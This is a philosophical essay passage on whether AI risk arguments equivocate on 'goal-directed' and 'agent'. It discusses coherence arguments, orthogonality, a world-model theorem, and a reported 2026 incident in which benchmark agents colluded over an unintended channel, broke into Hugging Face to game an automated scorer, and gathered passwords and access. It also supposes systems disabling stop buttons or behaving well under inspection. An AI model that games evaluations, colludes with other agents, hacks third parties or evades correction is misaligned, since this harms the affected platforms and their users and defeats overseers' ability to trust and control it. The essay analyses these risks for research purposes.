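Grace was less sure what training favours. In 2022 she guessed that training at the time produced something more like her rule-following robot, but noted that the argument concerns future systems. Language-model agents that now write and test software seem to do more than follow fixed rules.

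Grace illustrates her objection with a future in which some AI systems try to make Walmart profitable. They make strategic plans and business forecasts, but they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because nobody designed them to behave like that. This example is harder to accept than the tidying robot. A good business strategist has to consider plans that nobody foresaw, so something must stop the AI from considering the dangerous ones, and Grace doesn't explain what. But human strategists usually work within limits, so such a system isn't obviously impossible.

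In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that "goal-directed" in the risk argument means able to reliably achieve objectives. They argue that this ability becomes more dangerous as the objectives become more complex. A system that pursues complex objectives may adopt harmful subgoals, such as gaining power.

This reply removes the equivocation, because its definition is close to the behavioural notion and can be used in every premise. But it makes premise 2 harder to defend, because we now need a reason to think that a system that reliably achieves complex objectives will also seek power. One possible reason is that no list of rules could keep a company profitable for ten years in a changing market, so the system would have to search for plans. That is plausible, but it adds a bridge premise, the claim that systems that are agents in one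 sense tend to be agents in another.

Chalmers's test also shows that Grace's disagreement with Jenner and Treutlein is about more than a word. They can stop using "goal-directed" and still disagree about whether systems that achieve complex objectives will seek power nobody meant them to have.

### Coherence as a force

Coherence arguments about AI rely on the claim that others can exploit anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility. On this reasoning, if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, it will behave like a utility maximiser and therefore have goals. According to Bales and colleagues, Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have objected that the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility is less simple than this.

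Rohin Shah also objected that any behaviour, even that of a creature twitching on the ground, maximises some utility function tailored to fit it. Knowing that a system maximises utility therefore doesn't tell us how it will behave or whether it will be dangerous.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that an observer can make any behaviour look coherent without the creature being coherent. Suppose the twitching creature has conflicting preferences. If it can notice the conflict and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its behaviour will probably change too. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we should expect the second to drive off once its couple settles the argument.

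Her more practical example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes it upgraded for. The program might just enjoy agreeing to things, but if it wants to save money and get its owner a good membership, and has been weighing these aims inconsistently, it has a reason to change how it weighs them. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and more consistent competitors may do better.

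Grace argues that such changes usually make a system more forcefully goal-directed. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less effort getting them.

She had to use subscripts herself to make this argument, writing "goal-directed" with the subscript "Rohin" for behaviour that seems goal-directed to us, such as acting similarly across situations and gathering resources. Her argument therefore involves two notions. The pressure acts on preferences and beliefs inside the system, and the result is a change in behaviour. The first is closest to the mechanistic notion, though she doesn't require an explicitly represented goal or a search.

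Her subscripted term also affects premise 2. If gathering resources is part of what "goal-directed" means, goal-directed systems gather resources by definition, and the argument depends more on premise 1. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* avoids this by treating the pursuit of power as a consequence of goal-directedness.

Grace acknowledged that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature without anything like preferences, so they can't explain how an AI system comes to have preferences. Nobody knows how strong the force is either, and humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

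In 2022 Grace added that fixing one inconsistency can create another. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers both of those to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it compares oranges with pears and decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences still go in a circle. She suspected that changes like this are rarer than real improvements, but said she didn't know.

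### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a similar charge in 2021 about the word "intelligence". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out the version of the risk argument they criticise. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

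Müller and Cannon think the claim about control concerns general intelligence, a set of abilities that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A generally intelligent system could also reason about ethics, so they expect it to reconsider a harmful goal. For example, a system that wants to win at Go might realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it wouldn't also realise that doing so is bad.

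Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. Suppose a system whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and its present standard is the number of paperclips. It will therefore almost always keep its goal. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI offered to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips in return.

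He gives a similar answer about a system that plays Go. It can consider whether killing humans is bad, but if it takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", it will conclude that killing them isn't bad in itself. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

Häggström admits that his reply might fail if there are objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes the possibility reduces the risk without removing it. Bales and colleagues are also unconvinced by Müller and Cannon, because people have threatened large parts of humanity without first re-examining their own goals.

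Häggström's reply also seems to use "goal" in two senses. He takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve, which is close to the behavioural notion, so he rejects the idea that an AI might revise its goals without acting on the new ones. But a system that judges a proposed goal by its present one seems to be goal-directed_M.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a system with the goal of making paperclips couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that the system's goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. If goals are whatever a system acts to achieve, we can redescribe any change of goal in this way, so we can't use the claim that AI systems keep their goals to predict what they will do. The claim is a prediction only if the system represents a goal and uses it to judge changes. Häggström acknowledges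 that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

Bales and colleagues avoid the dispute over "intelligence" by not relying on a single notion of it. They say what matters is whether a system is highly capable at tasks that help it gain power. This is Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word, and it works well here because we can test abilities such as persuasion and weapons design separately.

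The term "goal-directed" is harder to drop. We could replace it with a claim about what a system would do if it had a chance to gain power, but none of the three reasons for premise 1 directly supports that claim. For example, buyers' demand for useful systems is evidence that AI will get things done, but only indirect evidence about what it would do with a chance to gain power.

### A missing link

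Suppose someone argues that a bank holds money, that a cottage stands on the bank of a river, and that there must therefore be money near the cottage. The argument is bad because "bank" changes meaning, but there may well be money near the cottage. Similarly, if the AI risk argument changes the meaning of "agent", a link is missing between its premises, but it doesn't follow that superhuman AI is safe.

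The missing step from goal-directed_B to goal-directed_M can still make a large difference to how worried we should be. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90 per cent sure that superhuman AI will be goal-directed_B, and 80 per cent sure that it will endanger people if it is goal-directed_M as well. To find the chance of danger by this route, she must multiply these figures by the chance that a goal-directed_B system will be goal-directed_M. If that chance is 90 per cent, the result is about 65 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, the result is about 14 per cent. Multiplying only the first two figures would wrongly give 72 per cent in both cases.

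The argument can also reach the same conclusion without instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues point out that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals.

Reassuring arguments about AI risk can also use "agent" in two senses. Someone might argue that a company's frozen model won't seek power because it isn't an agent and only agents seek power. The model may not be an agent on the causal-incentive notion. But the claim that only agents seek power is most plausible on the behavioural notion, because seeking power is a way of steering towards a target, and a frozen model can be an agent on that notion.

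## Can risk arguments be repaired if there are several concepts, and at what price?

There are three ways to repair a risk argument that uses "goal-directed" in different senses. We can use the term in only one sense, add a premise that connects two senses, or write a different argument.

### Holding to one meaning

Suppose a hospital uses a program to order its supplies. On the behavioural notion, premise 1 (that the system is goal-directed) is easy to check. We see whether the program finds another way to keep the shelves full when a supplier goes bankrupt or a lorry breaks down. Premise 3 (that its goals are the wrong ones) isn't much harder to check, because we may notice that the program fills the shelves with whatever is cheapest to stock and neglects what patients need.

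Premise 2, that goal-directed systems seek power and protect themselves, is the one weakened. Even if a program copes with every broken lorry, we don't learn from this what it would do if an administrator tried to switch it off. We could count being switched off as another disturbance that a goal-directed system must overcome, but then we would need evidence that the hospital's program is goal-directed in this more demanding sense.

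On the mechanistic notion, the program represents full shelves as its aim and compares plans for achieving that aim. Premise 2 becomes easier to believe, since a plin which somebody switches the program off may end with empty shelves. But premise 1 becomes weaker, because the hospital would pay just as much for a long list of ordering rules that kept the shelves full. Interpretability research can show what is inside a program, but its evidence of planning so far comes from cases like playing Sokoban and writing rhyming couplets.

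The mechanistic notion also weakens premise 3, though less obviously. Under the behavioural notion, bad orders are enough to show that the program steers towards the wrong target. Under the mechanistic notion, the orders might come from a clumsy habit, so we would have to find a represented goal before we could call it wrong.

### A bridge from competence to a world model

A bridge premise would let us use the behavioural notion in premise 1 and the mechanistic notion in premise 2. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that supplies part of such a premise. Roughly, any system that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned how its environment works.

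The theorem applies to simple environments with finitely many states, where the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the present state and the action taken. These chances never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two available actions and never chooses at random.

We give the agent a goal made of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then immediately switch on the dishwasher". A goal may also offer alternatives joined by "or", and its depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. A perfect agent has a δ of 0, and an agent whose chance of success can fall up to a fifth short of the best has a δ of 0.2.

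Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They prove that we can work out such estimates from the agent's choices alone, and that if the true probability is p and n is greater than 1, our estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001.

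The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch 70 per cent of the time, and that it has plenty of experience with the lever while we have none. We ask it to pull the lever ten times, with the goal that the hatch opens either at most r times or more than r times. Its first move must commit it to one of these two results.

The robot should bet on "more than 0" if r is 0, and on "at most 10", which can't fail, if r is 10. Somewhere in between, it will switch. The hatch has a 35 per cent chance of opening at most six times and a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so a perfect robot switches when r reaches 7. From that switch, we can infer that each pull opens the hatch with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, the range would be about 0.01 wide. We then do the same for every other action and state. An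 imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes our estimates less precise.

This works however engineers built or trained the robot, but it requires tasks with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely.

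A version of the method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Why the bridge stops short

We supply the robot's goal each time, and the robot tries for few openings or many depending on what we ask, so the theorem doesn't give it a final goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which produces a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers a world model from a policy and a goal. It doesn't show what the robot would do without instructions, or whether the robot would resist a change to its instructions.

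The theorem also does not show that the robot uses its world model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A lookup table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would be perfectly competent. We could extract a world model from it by offering it the same bets, although it never predicts anything or compares plans. The theorem therefore shows that a policy must contain certain information if it produces competent behaviour, but the mechanistic notion requires more than that.

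The assumption that every state is reachable from every other matters a great deal for arguments about AI risk, because it rules out anything irreversible, such as the robot's permanent shutdown or a person's death. Even Sokoban breaks this assumption, because a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out. The error bound is also too loose for rare events. If pulling the lever jams the hatch one time in a thousand, the bound for an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.005, five times the probability of a jam, so the agent needn't have learned that jams happen at all.

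Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, objects to two other assumptions, since real environments are often partly hidden and many real policies choose at random, and proves versions of the theorem without them. Agents that choose at random must still learn their environment, although we can recover it less accurately from their choices and δ has to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

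*World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes a more damaging criticism. If an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, we can invent a different environment in which the same policy would look just as competent, so we can't tell from the policy which environment the agent has learned. The paper argues that general agents are typically close to perfect only at certain critical steps, and its guarantees cover only those steps. This is compatible with the experiment by Richens and colleagues, because a method can have a low average error in one small environment without being reliable in all of them. But arguments about AI risk are usually about situations in which nobody has tested the system.

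The term "world model" can itself cause an equivocation. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. A reader who pictures a simulator that the robot consults before it acts will think the theorem proves more than it does. The word "model" causes a similar problem in the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem's "model" is only a policy that never chooses at random, and that such a policy could take the same action in every state.

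Other links between the concepts could start from different notions of agency. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a model of causes and effects. This result is closer to the causal-incentive notion, which also concerns adaptation. But having such a model is different from having a goal of one's own.

### What three links cost

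To get from competent behaviour to a system that resists correction, we might need three links. Competent systems have to contain world models, systems with world models have to use them to plan, and systems that plan have to serve some goal that they would protect against change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link has a probability of 0.8 of holding for superhuman AI. If the links are independent, the probability that all three hold is

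0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 0.51. Someone who found each step fairly convincing should therefore give the whole bridge little better than even odds, before considering the argument's other premises.

The links are probably not independent. Learning that a system plans may make us more confident that it also has a goal worth protecting. We should therefore multiply the chance of the first link by the chance of the second given the first, and by the chance of the third given both. The table keeps each link's own probability at 0.8 and changes only how the links are related.

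| Relation between the links | Probability that all three hold |
|---|---|
| At most one link ever fails | 0.40 |
| Independent | 0.51 |
| The second has a probability of 0.9 given the first, and the third 0.95 given both | 0.68 |
| They hold together or fail together | 0.80 |

A common cause would move the answer towards 0.80. For example, training on long and varied projects might favour detailed world models, planning and persistent goals all at once. But the links could also make one another less likely. A company might train a system on so many situations that it knows its environment very well and hardly ever needs to plan. The training that made the first link hold would then make the second less likely. We therefore can't calculate how much a bridge weakens the argument just by counting the links.

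### Separate arguments, with and without goals

Instead of building a bridge, we can write a different argument for each notion and ask less of each one.

- On the behavioural notion, we can argue that a system that steers reliably towards the wrong target will do harm, and will overcome the obstacles it is good at overcoming.
- On the intentional-stance notion, we can argue that a harmful goal which has predicted a system's behaviour in many settings will probably predict it in similar ones.
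- On the causal-incentive notion, we can argue that training will favour policies that influence people wherever influencing them earns reward.
- On the mechanistic notion, we can keep the original prediction about power, but only for systems that search widely over plans.

Only one of these arguments has to be right to establish a danger, whereas every step in a chain of reasoning has to be right. If three independent arguments each had a 0.3 probability of being right, the probability that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If they all depended on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as low as 0.3. The arguments also have different conclusions, so 0.66 would be the probability of some kind of danger, not specifically of an AI takeover.

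Wentworth's remark about nuclear weapons suggests an argument that doesn't mention goals. People are going to let AI systems make large, irreversible changes faster than anyone can check them, and some of those changes will be disastrous mistakes. For example, a program that controls a dam's gates could open them all and flood the valley because a faulty sensor indicates that the reservoir is about to overflow. We can understand and address this danger without deciding whether the program is an agent.

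This argument needs much less evidence than the original one. We can find out how quickly the gates open, whether an operator has to approve the command, and how often the sensors fail. The remedies are also familiar, such as a second sensor and a limit on how many gates can open in an hour.

However, the argument no longer predicts that the system will resist correction. If an operator wakes up in time and presses the stop button, the program has no reason to stop her. If it had been comparing plans for keeping the reservoir low, it might have expected her to interfere and disabled the button beforehand, or behaved well during inspections to keep control of the gates. The argument from mistakes gives us no reason to expect either.

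Dropping goals from the argument also removes a reason to think that ordinary engineering will fail. Engineers can usually repair a fault in an ordinary machine after an accident, but a system with a persistent goal might look for a way around the repair. Without goals, there can still be a strong case for caution, but it is strongest for systems whose first mistake would be too large to recover from. It also depends on people giving AI systems that much power, which they could decide not to do.

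### What the Hugging Face records support

An investigation published in August 2026 shows how the choice of concept affects what we can learn from evidence. In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of many AI agents, which were language models that could use software tools. The agents worked on separate tasks, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate through a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research.

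According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could get credit for tasks they hadn't solved properly. An AI classifier looked for motives in 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89, a broader interest in access to shared computers or passwords in 66, and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and said that the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart.

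On the behavioural notion, the records are good evidence that the agents steered towards a passing score. When one approach failed they tried others, and some looked for workarounds when Hugging Face's defences blocked them. It is less clear that each agent steered towards its own score. Some risked their own tasks to get information for the rest, although several of these already thought their own chances were close to nil. We might describe the whole group as the agent, and then one member's sacrifice could be a means to the group's target. The records also cover less than a week in one unusual setting, and OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

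The intentional-stance notion does well here too, because one false belief explains much of what the agents did. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They could have stopped there if they had wanted only the answers, but carrying on made sense if they wanted a passing score and believed in the check.

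This explanation wasn't obvious at first. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. That goal could explain the attack until people learned what the agents already had.

To apply the causal-incentive notion, we need to know what would have happened if the attack had had different effects. We could run the same agents again, tell them truthfully that the scorer checked only their answers, and see whether they left Hugging Face alone. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, even from its own researchers. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had called for research into that question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent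 root cause investigations*. The records contain a hint of adaptation, since one of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest when the attack turned up nothing useful. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

On the mechanistic notion, the agents' written reasoning is the best evidence. One agent compared the likely benefit of a risky experiment with the risk of failing its own task, and gave the experiment up. That looks like a comparison of plans, made in text the agent wrote before acting. To show that the comparison controlled the action, someone would have to change the reasoning and see whether the agent acted differently. Even that wouldn't reveal a final goal, because the agents might have valued passing for its own sake or had a strong habit of persisting at whatever task they were doing.

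The finding most relevant to the risk argument is that so many agents sought passwords and access to computers that might be useful later. This resembles the pursuit of power as a means to other goals. The records contain much less evidence about resistance to correction. When Hugging Face cut off access, at least some of the remaining agents noted that their passwords no longer worked and waited, or told the others. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the same investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after the period METR studied.

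The same records better support the argument from fast, large-scale mistakes. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the channel during the attack joined in, most of them within hours, and they copied private data that nobody can make private again. We can worry about this without knowing the agents' ultimate goals.

To get even this far, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to rely heavily on AI agents that made mistakes and often interpreted the studied agents' behavior charitably. If each concept needs separate evidence, we will need more investigations like this, and some will require experiments that METR could not run.

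### Links that a single word hides

With only one concept of agency, the same records can seem to show much more. Someone might reason that the AI agents persistently pursued a goal, that systems that pursue goals protect themselves, and that these agents would therefore have resisted any attempt to retrain them. Nobody tested the last step, but the argument sounds complete without it. A person who distinguishes the behavioural notion from the mechanistic one has to state the premise that connects them, and can then see that METR's evidence is barely relevant to it.

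So pluralism doesn't create the uncertainty that reduced the combined probability of our three links to 0.51. If the links are independent, a monist who assumes they come together and gives the whole bridge 0.8 is overconfident. But if steering, planning and protecting a goal have a common cause, a pluralist who treats them as separate and multiplies their probabilities will be too sceptical. She may also spend years testing three links when she could have learned nearly as much from testing one.

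Experiments could show whether it is more dangerous to treat planning and resistance to goal changes as one concept or as two. Suppose researchers tested 100 systems that steer well and found that 80 plan. If 78 of those 80 also resisted changes to their goals, a test for planning would be a good substitute for a test of resistance, and we would lose little by using one word for both. If only 40 did, anyone who used the word to infer resistance from planning would be wrong about half the planners.
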